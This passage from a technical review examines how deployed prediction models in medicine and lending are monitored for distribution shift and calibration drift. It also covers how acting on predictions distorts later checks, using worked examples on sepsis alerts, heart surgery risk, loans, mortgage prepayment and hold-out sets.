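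Nguyen and colleagues look for disagreement between models instead. Their method, D3M, generates many variants of the deployed model that fit the original data about equally well, then finds the one that disagrees most with the deployed model on a batch of new cases. It raises an alarm if this disagreement is larger than on nearly all batches of old data. The table shows how often several methods detected three shifts known to reduce accuracy, using 50 new cases and a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, has to train new models during monitoring.

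| Method | Heart patients from other hospitals | Newly collected photographs | Tissue slides from other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on inputs | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| MMD with a learned similarity function | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The two input tests almost never detected the new photographs, which other researchers had collected to resemble the original test set, even though the deployed model was less accurate on them. D3M's results for heart patients had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs. It raised few alarms on the hospital records where performance fell little. Because D3M computes disagreement between models from inputs alone, its guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift.

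### Correcting model-made labels with a few true ones

A small number of true outcomes can replace these assumptions. In prediction-powered risk monitoring, Zhang and colleagues let another model label most cases and use the true labels to correct its mistakes. The estimated loss is the sum of two parts:

- η times the average loss on the unlabelled cases, judged by the model-made labels;
- the average loss on the labelled cases, judged by the true labels, minus η times their average loss judged by the model-made labels.

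The number η controls how much the estimate relies on the model-made labels. Suppose η = 1 and these labels give an error rate of 12% on 1,000 unlabelled cases. On 100 labelled cases they give 13%, but the true error rate is 18%. The 5-point difference is added to the 12%, so the estimate is 17%. If both groups of cases come from the same distribution, the mistakes in the model-made labels cancel on average, however bad they are. The monitor then computes confidence limits as in supervised risk monitoring, and the same limit on false alarms applies.

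Good model-made labels make the estimate less noisy. Suppose each step provides one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases, and the deployed model's error rate is 20% under both kinds of label. The variance from the true label alone is 0.16. If, in 6% of cases, the deployed model is right under one kind of label and wrong under the other, the combined estimate with η = 1 has a variance of about 0.07. If this happens in 20% of cases, the variance is 0.21, which is higher than with the true label alone. Using earlier data to set a smaller η can avoid this. A larger η also widens the range of possible estimates, which loosens the confidence limit, so it helps only if it reduces the noise enough to make up for this.

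Zhang and colleagues compared this method with supervised monitoring in the image and language-model experiments from the previous section. At each step, they added 15 unlabelled cases to the one case with a true label. The last column of the table gives the new approximate alarm times, in steps.

| Task | Loss exceeds the limit | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with model-made labels added |
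|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, increasingly noisy images | 600 | 800 | 760 |
| Small language model, harder questions | 280 | 530 | 500 |

A monitor with no true labels raised no alarm for the images during the experiment. The gain over true labels alone was modest, 40 steps for the images and 30 for the questions, and depended on the labelling model. With η adjusted during monitoring, the alarm for the questions came on average at step 509 with the weakest of five labelling models and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1.

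The correction works only if the labelled cases are representative. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) shows how to reweight them when they are not. If one in four cases of a certain kind has a label, each labelled case of that kind gets a weight of 3 to represent the three unlabelled ones. Reweighting can't help a bank that never lends to a certain kind of applicant, because it has no outcomes for those applicants.

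The method also needs true labels during monitoring. An expert can check a tissue slide or an answer to a question on the same day, so the obstacle there is cost, and this method helps by getting more information from a few labels. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) also selects for labelling the cases that add most to the uncertainty of its performance estimate. For a thirty-day death rate or a loan default, nobody can supply the true label early.

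## How long do models stay calibrated in use?

Some models have lost their calibration within months, and others have kept most of it for years. Nearly all the evidence comes from old records. Researchers fit a model to the early years, freeze it, and score later cases whose outcomes they already know. This method shows how patients or borrowers changed, but it leaves out the delay before outcomes are known in real use and any effect the predictions would have had on treatment.

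### Clinical models that kept ranking well

Van Calster and colleagues describe a study at US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals. Sharon Davis's group fitted several models to admissions from 2003 to predict hospital-acquired kidney injury, then tested them on admissions up to 2012. The AUC stayed near 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk. Over the same period, the share of patients with a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If nothing else had changed, a model calibrated in 2003 would have predicted 24% too many injuries by 2012. But patients also became older, and more of them had cancer or diabetes.

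The type of model made some difference. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, compared seven methods on kidney injury and on death within 30 days of admission. All seven kept their ability to rank patients by risk but lost calibration, and random forests and neural networks drifted less than most regressions. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, describes a study of hospital readmissions with the opposite result. The calibration slope of logistic regression stayed close to 1 in later periods, while the slopes of two tree-based methods were between 0.88 and 0.93. A hospital therefore can't infer from the algorithm alone how often to check its model.

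Calibration drifted further in heart surgery. EuroSCORE predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after an operation, and Van Calster and colleagues report its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths therefore halved, from 0.73 to 0.37. If the model's average prediction had been corrected only once, in 2001, the model would have predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred in 2011.

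Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024) studied newer models for the same task in *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*. They trained five models on 157,196 UK operations from 2012 to 2016 and tested them on 69,891 from January 2017 to March 2019. The models' ranking of patients by risk appeared to worsen more than their calibration. Along the fitted trend lines, the AUC of XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, fell by 0.018 from 0.843 over the 27 months, and a neural network's fell by 0.038 from 0.831. The neural network's ECE rose by only 0.0014 from 0.009, and logistic regression's hardly changed.

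The fall in AUC is less certain than the published p-values, all below 0.0001, suggest. Dong and colleagues ran several of their tests on 1,000 resamples of the same operations, which added no new patients. A month had about 2,600 operations and 70 deaths, so a monthly AUC has a standard error of about 0.03. A line fitted to 27 monthly values estimates the total change with a standard error of about 0.02, so XGBoost's decline could easily be due to chance.

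Their ECE of 0.36 for EuroSCORE II, the successor to EuroSCORE, also cannot be right as reported. The average prediction was about 3%, and about 3% of patients died. ECE is the average gap between predictions and observed frequencies, so it cannot exceed the sum of those two figures, about 0.06.

### Decision curve analysis

Neither AUC nor ECE shows whether a drift changed anybody's treatment. Decision curve analysis counts the decisions that follow from a model. If doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk is at least τ, then

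net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) · τ/(1 − τ),

where N is the number of patients, TP the number treated who have the event, and FP the number treated who do not. The factor τ/(1 − τ) follows from the threshold. Doctors who treat at a risk of 20% accept four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each unnecessary treatment counts a quarter as much. The analyst plots net benefit against the threshold, next to the curves for treating everyone and treating nobody.

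At a threshold of 20%, the hospital's model B selects 200 of 1,000 patients, of whom 60 die. Its net benefit is 0.060 − 0.140 × 0.25 = 0.025. Model C, which halves every predicted risk, selects nobody and has a net benefit of 0, so its miscalibration loses the equivalent of 25 necessary treatments per 1,000 patients. At a threshold of 10%, both models have a net benefit of 0.044.

The range of thresholds therefore matters. Dong and colleagues averaged net benefit over all thresholds, including many that no surgeon would use for a risk of about 3%, and added the benefit of leaving survivors untreated. They then extended a 27-month trend by nearly eleven years, to January 2030, and called the neural network's projected fall in this measure from 0.904 to 0.881 clinically significant. Neither the average nor such a long extrapolation supports that conclusion.

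### More alerts without a change in AUC

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) applied decision curves to six models at two German hospitals. Each hospital had one model for delirium, one for sepsis and one for acute kidney injury. The models at hospital M, a community hospital, were trained on records up to 2017, and those at hospital H, a heart and diabetes centre, on records from 2017 and 2018. The test years ran to 2021. No model's AUC differed significantly between any two years.

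Calibration was less stable. At hospital M, the curves for sepsis and delirium moved away from the diagonal at higher predicted risks, and at hospital H the sepsis curve shifted slightly. ECE did not clearly rise, but such a shift can have little effect on it because few patients have a high predicted risk. The number of alerts from the sepsis model at hospital M also rose every year.

| Year | Patients with sepsis | Patients with an alert | Patients alerted per sepsis case | AUC |
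|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.67% | 11.86% | 7.1 | 0.963 |
| 2019 | 1.49% | 13.12% | 8.8 | 0.964 |
| 2020 | 1.24% | 14.65% | 11.8 | 0.955 |
| 2021 | 1.66% | 17.17% | 10.3 | 0.956 |

The increase in alert rates began before the COVID-19 pandemic. The study links it to the number of observations in patient records, which rose each year. Records also grew at hospital H, but its alert rates stayed level.

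The study concludes that the models remained equally useful, because their decision curves did not differ significantly between years at the relevant thresholds. For sepsis at hospital M, this conclusion depends heavily on the low weight given to each false alert, which is only 0.027 at the alert threshold of 2.67% risk. Sepsis was as common in 2021 as in 2018 and the share of missed cases was stable, so nearly all of the additional 5.3 alerts per 100 patients were false. They lower net benefit by about 0.0015, which is about 9% of the 0.0166 that a perfect model would achieve. A significance test can easily miss a loss of that size. The calculation also does not account for the possibility that staff respond less to alerts when more of them are false.

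Fixed laboratory criteria define kidney injury, whereas the labels for sepsis and delirium came from discharge codes, and coding habits change. The researchers hypothesize that this is why the kidney-injury model stayed calibrated. They ruled out sample size and prevalence as explanations, because the model still showed no shift when they reduced the sample or made kidney injury rarer. Several of the researchers work for Dedalus HealthCare, which developed the models.

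### When recalibration is enough in medicine

If a model still ranks patients well, adjusting its probabilities should be enough, and most clinical comparisons support this. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that every updating strategy was better than leaving the model alone. Strategies that re-estimated the whole model never did better than recalibration, and often needed far more data to do as well because they had more parameters to estimate. According to *Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System*, the VA recalibrates its hospital mortality model every year to keep up with changes in diagnosis, coding, treatment and outcomes.

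*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* followed models that predicted 28-day survival for patients in hospital with COVID-19. After every 500 patients, a monitor checked the latest 2,000 and updated a model if its integrated calibration index exceeded 0.03. This index is the average absolute gap between the predictions and a smoothed calibration curve. For the study's main risk calculator, updating reduced the index by about 0.10, so without it the predictions would have been wrong by at least ten percentage points on average. All updating methods gave similar AUCs, and changing only the intercept worked almost as well as changing both the intercept and the slope.

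Updating can also make a model worse. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* tested updating methods on predictions of death from COVID-19 within 70 days and found no method that was best in every period. In the second test period, the original model had a C-index (a version of the AUC for survival data) of 0.94, compared with 0.91 for a refitted model. The original model also had the best calibration intercept in the last period. An update helps only if the next period resembles the data used for the update more than it resembles the original data, which may not be the case in an epidemic that comes in waves.

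Monitoring a model can show when an update is worthwhile. Elayan and colleagues summarise a later six-year study by Davis's group of a model that predicts kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation. Surveillance led the group to retrain the model once and recalibrate it twice. The updated model was better calibrated than the original, which overpredicted risk.

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied an early warning system for death in hospital at seven large hospitals in the Toronto area. Healthcare in Europe's *Responsible deployment of medical AI* reports that two kinds of retraining were important for limiting harm from data shifts. Transfer learning adapts a model trained in one setting to another, and continual learning keeps updating it as new data arrive. The monitoring did not use outcomes, according to *Managing Data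 Shifts in Clinical AI*, so outcomes were still needed to confirm that a detected shift was harmful.

### Fixed, scheduled and triggered updates in lending

Recalibration was less successful in a lending study. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, used 1.35 million loans issued between June 2007 and December 2018, about 20% of which ended in default. They trained a boosted-tree model on loans issued before 2010 and compared four ways of maintaining it through 2018.

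The triggered policy used a drift score for the borrowers' features and the model's latest ECE and AUC. It called for no action when drift was small and for recalibration when drift was moderate and the ECE was too high. Severe drift led to retraining, followed by recalibration if either the ECE or the AUC had failed. The table gives averages over nine years. Volatility is the average absolute year-to-year change in AUC plus the same average for ECE.

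| Policy | AUC | ECE | Brier score | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.1468 | 0.032 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.1449 | 0.042 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.1400 | 0.031 |
| Update when triggered (one retraining, two recalibrations) | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.1429 | 0.029 |

Yearly recalibration achieved nearly the same ECE as yearly retraining but only about 28% of retraining's improvement in Brier score. The rest of the improvement came from better ranking, which recalibration cannot provide. The original model's limited training data may explain this gap more than drift does. That model was trained on only two and a half years of loans, so retraining added more data as well as newer data.

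Recalibrating every year also made the model's performance less steady. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that the fitted curve followed short-term noise. With roughly 150,000 loans a year on average, noise seems too small to explain all of the unsteadiness. A correction based on last year's defaults will also be wrong whenever this year's default rate differs.

Rahman and Tabassum favour the triggered policy because it had the lowest volatility and cost 73% less than yearly retraining. They count each retraining as five units of cost and each recalibration as one, and report a total of 12 units for the triggered policy and 45 for yearly retraining. The triggered policy's one retraining and two recalibrations come to only 7 units, so its total probably includes the initial training, which they leave out of the total for never updating.

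The result for volatility is weak evidence. Volatility rises as much with a sudden improvement as with a sudden decline, so a model that is equally bad every year scores perfectly. Rahman and Tabassum also chose the trigger thresholds that gave the lowest volatility within a limit on updating, using the same nine years on which they compared the policies. The 95% confidence interval is 0.026 to 0.069 for triggered updates and 0.028 to 0.066 for yearly retraining, so the two overlap almost completely. A setting with one fewer recalibration had higher volatility but a better ECE (0.026 instead of 0.032) and a slightly better Brier score.

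All four policies also assumed that the lender knew each year's defaults by the end of that year. A lender who has to wait up to three years would be updating with much older loans, so any update would probably help less.

### Separating the level from the slope in mortgages

When mortgage rates fall, many borrowers refinance and pay off their old loans early. A model of these prepayments may then predict far too few, even if it still identifies the borrowers most likely to prepay. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) separates the question of how many loans will be prepaid from the question of which ones, using data on 1.3 million loans from Freddie Mac, a US company that buys and securitises mortgages.

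Write θ for the log-odds that the model assigns to a loan. In month t, the true log-odds of prepayment are α_t + β_t · θ, where α_t is the calibration intercept and β_t the slope. Take two loans with stated probabilities of 1% and 4%, and suppose that exactly one of them prepays. The probability that it is the second loan is

e^(α + βθ₂) / (e^(α + βθ₁) + e^(α + βθ₂)) = e^(βθ₂) / (e^(βθ₁) + e^(βθ₂)).

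The intercept cancels because e^α multiplies every term. With a slope of 1, the probability is 80%, and with a slope of 0.5 it is 67%. A refinancing wave that triples the odds for both loans changes neither figure. The same cancellation works for any number of loans once the analyst fixes how many prepaid. The monthly count is evidence about the level, while which loans prepaid is evidence about the slope alone.

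An analyst who instead holds the intercept at its original value and estimates only the slope will mistake a change in the intercept for a change in the slope. In Xu's data, slopes estimated this way had a correlation of −0.96 with the intercept, and the correlation was the same in simulated data with a constant slope. Estimating both the intercept and the slope each month avoids the problem and gives almost exactly the same slopes as Xu's method. But fixing the count lets the monthly results form an e-process for the slope, with a guarantee against false alarms that holds however the level changes.

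Xu followed one model retrained every January on the previous ten years of data and several models frozen in different years. Each month's test used 20,000 loans. The development period ran from 2004 to 2015. Xu held out the data from January 2016 to August 2025 until the analysis was fixed.

### What made the monthly AUC move

To find out how much of the variation in monthly AUC reflected a changing slope, Xu kept each month's real loans and number of prepayments but redrew at random which loans prepaid, with the slope fixed at its 2001 to 2003 value of 0.759. For the retrained model, the redrawn data reproduced 78% of the variance in monthly AUC in development (95% interval 57% to 100%) and 70% in the holdout (48% to 100%). Most of the movement in monthly AUC could therefore have come from chance, the mix of loans and the number of prepayments.

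These percentages are not exact shares of a whole. They depend on the chosen slope, and with a slope of 1 they rise to 90% and 86%. For the model frozen in 2015, the redrawn AUCs varied 2.7 times as much as the real ones. The slope also changed, since a constant slope reproduced only 38% of the variance in the retrained model's monthly slope estimates in development. The AUC therefore varied a good deal for reasons other than the slope, and changes in the slope were hard to detect from it.

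### Which alarms went off

Xu ran three monitors:

- The level monitor tests whether the intercept has moved more than 0.10 from zero, with the slope held at 1. A shift of 0.10 changes the odds by about 10%.
- The slope-limit monitor tests whether the slope has fallen below 0.646, and has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.
- The slope-change monitor starts a new confidence interval for the slope every month and raises an alarm when no single slope lies in all of them. Its guarantee is weaker, an average of at least 20 months between false alarms.

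| Model | Start of monitoring | Level alarm | Slope-limit alarm | Slope-change alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained yearly | January 2004 | January 2004 | None | January 2005, upward |
| Frozen in 2003 | January 2004 | January 2004 | None | March 2005, downward |
| Frozen in 2009 | January 2010 | January 2010 | None | August 2011, downward |
| Retrained yearly | January 2016 | January 2018 | None | August 2019, upward |
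| Frozen in 2015 | January 2016 | January 2018 | None | April 2018, downward |

Yearly retraining did not keep the level right. In the holdout, the level alarm went off in the same month for the retrained and the frozen model, and the evidence was above the threshold in about 60% of all months for both. Retraining seemed to improve the slope. The frozen model's overall slope was 0.760 over the holdout, while the retrained model's was 0.907 over the whole period from 2004 to 2025.

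The upward alarm in January 2005 coincided with the first retraining after monitoring began, so it probably reflects the new model's scale and not a change in borrowers. After the upward alarm in August 2019, the retrained model's average slope was slightly lower than before, at 0.927 compared with 0.954. The downward alarm for the model frozen in 2015 is harder to dismiss, because fewer than 2% of simulations with that model's loans and a constant slope raised any alarm over the same 116 months.

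The table shows no slope-limit alarms, but the models could still have been miscalibrated. The limit of 0.646 is below the slope of 0.759 measured in 2001 to 2003, when the model's predictions were already too extreme. In development, the only slope-limit alarm was for a separate regression model, in May 2007, and it disappeared when Xu allowed for a curved relation between stated and true log-odds.

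Xu registered the hypotheses before downloading the loan data, and several failed. The registered slope monitor was supposed to raise an alarm for the frozen model in the holdout, but it did not. Xu chose the slope-limit monitor as the main slope test only after seeing the outcomes. The registered monitor was also supposed to be at least twice as fast as the best alternative. In simulations with 4,000 loans a month and a slope that fell from 1 to 0.55, it took a median of 45 months to raise an alarm, while the fastest alternative took 16. But that alternative also raised alarms in about 81% of runs in which only the level had changed.

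### How the cases compare

| Case | How fast calibration moved | Whether AUC showed it | Whether recalibration was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury, VA | Gradually over nine years | No | Mostly, in a later study of a similar model |
| Sepsis, hospital M | Within four years | No | Proposed but not tested |
| COVID-19 survival | During the pandemic | No | Yes, almost with the intercept alone |
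| Consumer loans | Varied from year to year | Yes, ranking also worsened | No, most of the gain came from retraining |
| Mortgage prepayment | Level within two years, slope of frozen models within 14 to 27 months | Poorly | For the level, but not for slopes that differ between groups of loans |

An overall slope can hide opposite errors in different groups, as in the last entry. For the model frozen in 2003, Xu estimated a slope of 0.73 on the newest loans, where its predictions were too extreme, and 1.20 on the oldest, where they were not extreme enough. A single correction multiplies both slopes by the same number, so it cannot bring both to 1.

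The effect on decisions has been studied least. For the tenth of loans most likely to prepay in the mortgage data, considering evidence about the slope as well as the error in level explained at most another 2.1% of the variance in prediction errors. Xu did not calculate the effect on cash flows, which would matter more to an investor. On this evidence, correcting the level is more urgent than reacting to every change in slope.

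With fewer cases, it takes longer to detect a change in the slope. Xu simulated a model with a constant true slope of 0.90 and measured how long it took for the whole confidence band to fall below 1. Among runs where this happened, the median time was 2 months with 50,000 loans, 4 with 20,000, 13 with 5,000 and 26 with 2,000. With the smallest portfolio, a lender who retrains every January would have replaced the model twice before monitoring could establish that its predictions were too extreme.

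## What if acting on a prediction changes the outcome it is checked against?

The predictions of a clinical model in use are meant to influence treatment, unlike those in most of the long-term studies. When a prediction changes the outcome it concerns, researchers call it performative prediction. One example is TREWS, a system that warns hospital doctors of sepsis. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) report in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that TREWS alerts made doctors more likely to order antibiotics and quicker to do so, and that the system reduced deaths and organ failure. Any later check of its predictions has to use patients whose care the system may have changed.

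### Predictions that defeat themselves

Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk of some event for each of 1,000 patients, which is their true risk without treatment. Doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 30%. The treatment halves the risk, so 200 patients have the event. The model predicted 400, so in a calibration check its probabilities appear twice as high as they should be.

If the hospital recalibrates the model to predict 20%, the next 1,000 similar patients fall below the treatment threshold. They go untreated, and 400 of them have the event. The next recalibration raises the prediction to 40% again, and the cycle repeats.

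In this example, the patients and the disease have not changed. A patient's outcome is Y(0) without treatment and Y(1) with it. The model predicts Y(0), but the hospital can observe only Y(1) for a patient it treats. The check therefore compares a correct prediction of Y(0) with a measurement of Y(1).

Repeated retraining can also make predictions settle instead of swinging back and forth, but settling isn't necessarily better. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a person whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% with full treatment. If a score of 30% prompts a milder treatment that lowers the risk to 30%, the score is calibrated and retraining doesn't change it. The person's risk is still three times what it would be with full treatment.

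Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned in 2019 that prognostic models would become "victims of their own success". When a model's predictions prompt treatment, more effective treatment makes the model look less accurate. University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a study which found that acting on predictions can worsen the later performance of both the model in use and other models. For instance, a successful sepsis alert could make a separate model appear to overestimate hospital deaths. An ordinary drift detector can't identify the cause of the drift, but *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists one method, CB-PDD, designed to distinguish drift caused by the model from drift caused by something else.

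### Predictions that come true

Acting on a prediction can also make it more accurate while harming patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) give an example in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. A cancer centre has offered radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model of six-month survival and then offers radiotherapy only to patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the patients who benefit most.

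Suppose the two groups are equally large, and with radiotherapy 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survive six months. Without radiotherapy, only 20% of the second group survive that long. Once the centre follows the model and stops giving the second group radiotherapy, monitoring would show the AUC rising from 0.65 to 0.75, because the survival gap between the groups has widened.

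Calibration reveals a problem at first, since the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which 20% survive. But if the centre responds by retraining, the model will predict 20%, doctors will continue to withhold radiotherapy, and 20% will survive. The model is now perfectly calibrated, and for every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 die who would have lived with radiotherapy. The same can happen from the first day if the centre imports a model from a hospital that never treated such patients. Checking that model against the centre's own old records would reveal the problem, but checking it against outcomes once it is guiding treatment would not.

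*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance is below 10%, so the patient goes without it and dies. After several years of such decisions, the retrained model predicts a 0% chance. Improvements in ECMO that might have saved these patients never show up in the data.

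Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both on the old records and in use, then either nobody's treatment changed or the change made no difference to the outcome. This is because the model's predictions equal the event rates under both the old and new treatment policies, so those rates must be the same. They call such a model useless for treatment decisions, which goes slightly too far. A model that identifies patients for whom a treatment doesn't change the outcome could spare them its side effects and remain calibrated.

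The proof also assumes only two kinds of patient, each with its own prediction. In a real hospital, a new policy could help half the patients with a given prediction and harm the other half equally, leaving their average outcome unchanged. Even so, stable calibration is poor evidence that a model is improving the outcome it predicts, because if using the model prevents many events, its predicted risks should start to exceed the observed event rate.

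Whether a change in AUC is a good or bad sign depends on what doctors did before. The table gives van Amsterdam and colleagues' results for the two-group case, in which doctors had previously treated either everyone or no one and the mix of patients stays the same.

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Earlier practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a poor predicted outcome | Treated nobody | Harm | Benefit |
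| Patients with a poor predicted outcome | Treated everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treated nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treated everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the last row. A hospital that withdrew every model with a falling AUC would also withdraw some that were saving lives. The paper relies on proofs and simulations, so it doesn't show how often either mistake occurs in practice.

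### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender has no outcomes for the applicants it refuses. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 applicants a 10% risk of default, and loan officers look at their papers, approve 600 and refuse 400. Of the 600, 36 default, which is 6%, so the model seems to overstate the risk. But if the lender had approved all 1,000, the default rate could have been anywhere from 3.6% (if none of the refused applicants defaulted) to 43.6% (if all of them did).

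To narrow this range, the lender could assume that refused applicants would have defaulted as often as approved ones with the same recorded details, though that is doubtful if the officers had good reasons for refusing them. It could instead approve some of the refused applicants at random. If it lends to 100 of the 400 and 16 default, that suggests 64 defaults among all 400, and so 100 among the 1,000, as the model predicted. This estimated default rate of 10% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The lender loses money on the 16 bad loans, and 16 people are left with debts they could not repay.

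*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) points out a similar problem in diagnostic testing, called verification bias. If only patients with a positive test go on to have a biopsy, nobody learns how many cancers the test missed. Statisticians use much the same methods for missing outcomes and altered outcomes, because in both cases they need to know what would have happened under a different decision.

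### Monitoring only untreated patients

The simplest remedy is to check the model on patients whom doctors did not treat, since their outcomes are still Y(0). This costs nothing extra and changes nobody's care. The AUC and average error rate for these patients are misleading, because doctors mostly leave low-risk patients untreated. Calibration at a given prediction is more reliable, because if doctors decide from the prediction alone, untreated patients with a 40% prediction have the same average risk as treated patients with that prediction.

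Doctors usually have information that the model doesn't use. Suppose half of the 1,000 patients with a 40% prediction have a worrying symptom that the model leaves out. Without treatment, 60% of them would have the event, compared with 20% of the other half. Doctors treat 80% of the patients with the symptom and 20% of those without it. That leaves 100 untreated patients with the symptom, of whom 60 have the event, and 400 without it, of whom 80 do. The event rate among untreated patients is 140 in 500, or 28%, although the model's 40% is the correct untreated risk for the whole group.

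Feng and colleagues (2022) identify two conditions under which untreated patients are still enough to detect drift. The first is that recorded information accounts for the link between treatment and risk. If the hospital records the symptom, the analyst can monitor patients with and without it separately. The second is that the selection bias stays constant. In the example, the untreated rate is 12 points too low. If everyone's risk rises by ten points, the untreated rate rises from 28% to 38%, and the monitor can detect the change without measuring the true level. This second condition supports a claim that calibration has not changed, but not that the model is calibrated.

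Doctors may change whom they treat just when the model begins to fail, which would break the second condition. In a simulation of this worst case, the monitor's power fell by 30%. Heavy reliance on the model can also delay detection. When simulated doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, and the drift was largest among high-risk patients, detection took much longer because few of those patients remained untreated. When the drift was equally large at both ends of the risk scale, how much doctors relied on the model made little difference.

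Feng and colleagues also tried the method on 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicts nausea after an operation. The monitor raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggested that the change had begun that May, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The records were historical and no doctor had seen the predictions, so this tested monitoring of untreated patients, not feedback from a deployed model.

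### Weighting by the chance of treatment

If the hospital records everything that affects both treatment and risk, the analyst can also let each untreated patient stand in for similar patients who received treatment:

estimated risk without treatment = (1/N) · Σ_i (1 − A_i) · Y_i / e_i.

Here N is the number of patients, A_i is 1 if patient i was treated and 0 if not, and e_i is the chance that a patient like i goes untreated. In the example, e_i is 0.2 for patients with the symptom, so each untreated one counts five times and 60 events become 300. For patients without the symptom, e_i is 0.8, so each untreated one counts 1.25 times and 80 events become 100. The total is 400 events in 1,000 patients, which gives the correct 40%.

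The unequal weights make the estimate noisier, so the 500 untreated patients provide about as much information as 320 with equal weights. Weighting again fails if a group has no usable outcomes, for example because doctors treat every patient with the symptom. This becomes more likely as the model improves, because doctors then follow it more closely. The analyst also has to estimate e_i from a period after deployment but before monitoring starts, watch for changes in e_i, and assume that the hospital recorded every relevant factor, which no data can prove.

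A model can instead predict the risk under each treatment option, as Balcarcel and colleagues suggest. In the first example, it would predict 40% without treatment and 20% with it, and the 200 events among treated patients would match the second figure. Developing such a model requires data from a randomised trial or, again, the assumption that the records contain the reasons for doctors' choices.

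### Randomising the treatment

Random assignment removes the need for that assumption because the analyst knows each patient's chance of treatment. It is ethical only when doctors have no good reason to prefer one option for the patient. Feng and colleagues (2023) simulated a case where this condition might hold, using a model that predicts unplanned readmission to hospital. Doctors either schedule a follow-up appointment within five days or discharge the patient without one.

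They compared three things to monitor, with and without randomisation: the model's average accuracy among patients it classed as high or low risk, the same accuracy within chosen subgroups, and whether the predicted risks were too extreme in any subgroup. Checking for risks that were too extreme detected drift fastest of the methods that allowed for feedback. It needs no weights, but an alarm may mean only that the model was miscalibrated from the start.

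Randomisation sped up detection when the drift affected patients with follow-up appointments, a group that was smaller when doctors made the decisions themselves. It slowed detection when the drift affected patients without follow-up appointments. A monitor that ignored feedback was the fastest when the whole population drifted, partly because deployment alone had already lowered its accuracy measure. In other settings it was among the slowest. Every simulation included drift, so the comparison provides little evidence about false alarms.

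### Withholding predictions from a random group

A less intrusive experiment withholds the prediction but not the treatment. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) proposed a hold-out set, a group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. Doctors treat them as they would without a score, and the hospital uses their outcomes to check and retrain the model. Because the group is selected at random, it resembles the other patients, unlike patients who had a score but went untreated.

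The hold-out set measures risk under usual care, not risk without treatment. If doctors without a score treated half of the 1,000 patients with a 40% untreated risk, choosing them more or less at random, 300 of the 1,000 would have the event. A model retrained on all 1,000 would predict a 30% risk, so the hospital would have to set its treatment threshold for risk under usual care.

Estimating a 40% risk to within five percentage points takes about 370 patients. If these patients had no score and therefore went untreated, about 74 would have an event that treatment would have prevented. The mistaken recalibration in the first example causes as many preventable events in every 370 patients for as long as it lasts. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the total harm from a well-designed hold-out scheme grows as N^(2/3) for N patients. With eight times as many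 patients, the scheme therefore does four times the harm, whereas a lasting error in everyone's predictions does eight times the harm. They conclude that it can be unethical not to have a hold-out set.

A hold-out set harms different patients from the ones it benefits. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues discuss a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. Pregnant women in the hold-out set would receive the best care available without the score, but doctors would choose less accurately who needs aspirin, so more of these women would develop pre-eclampsia.

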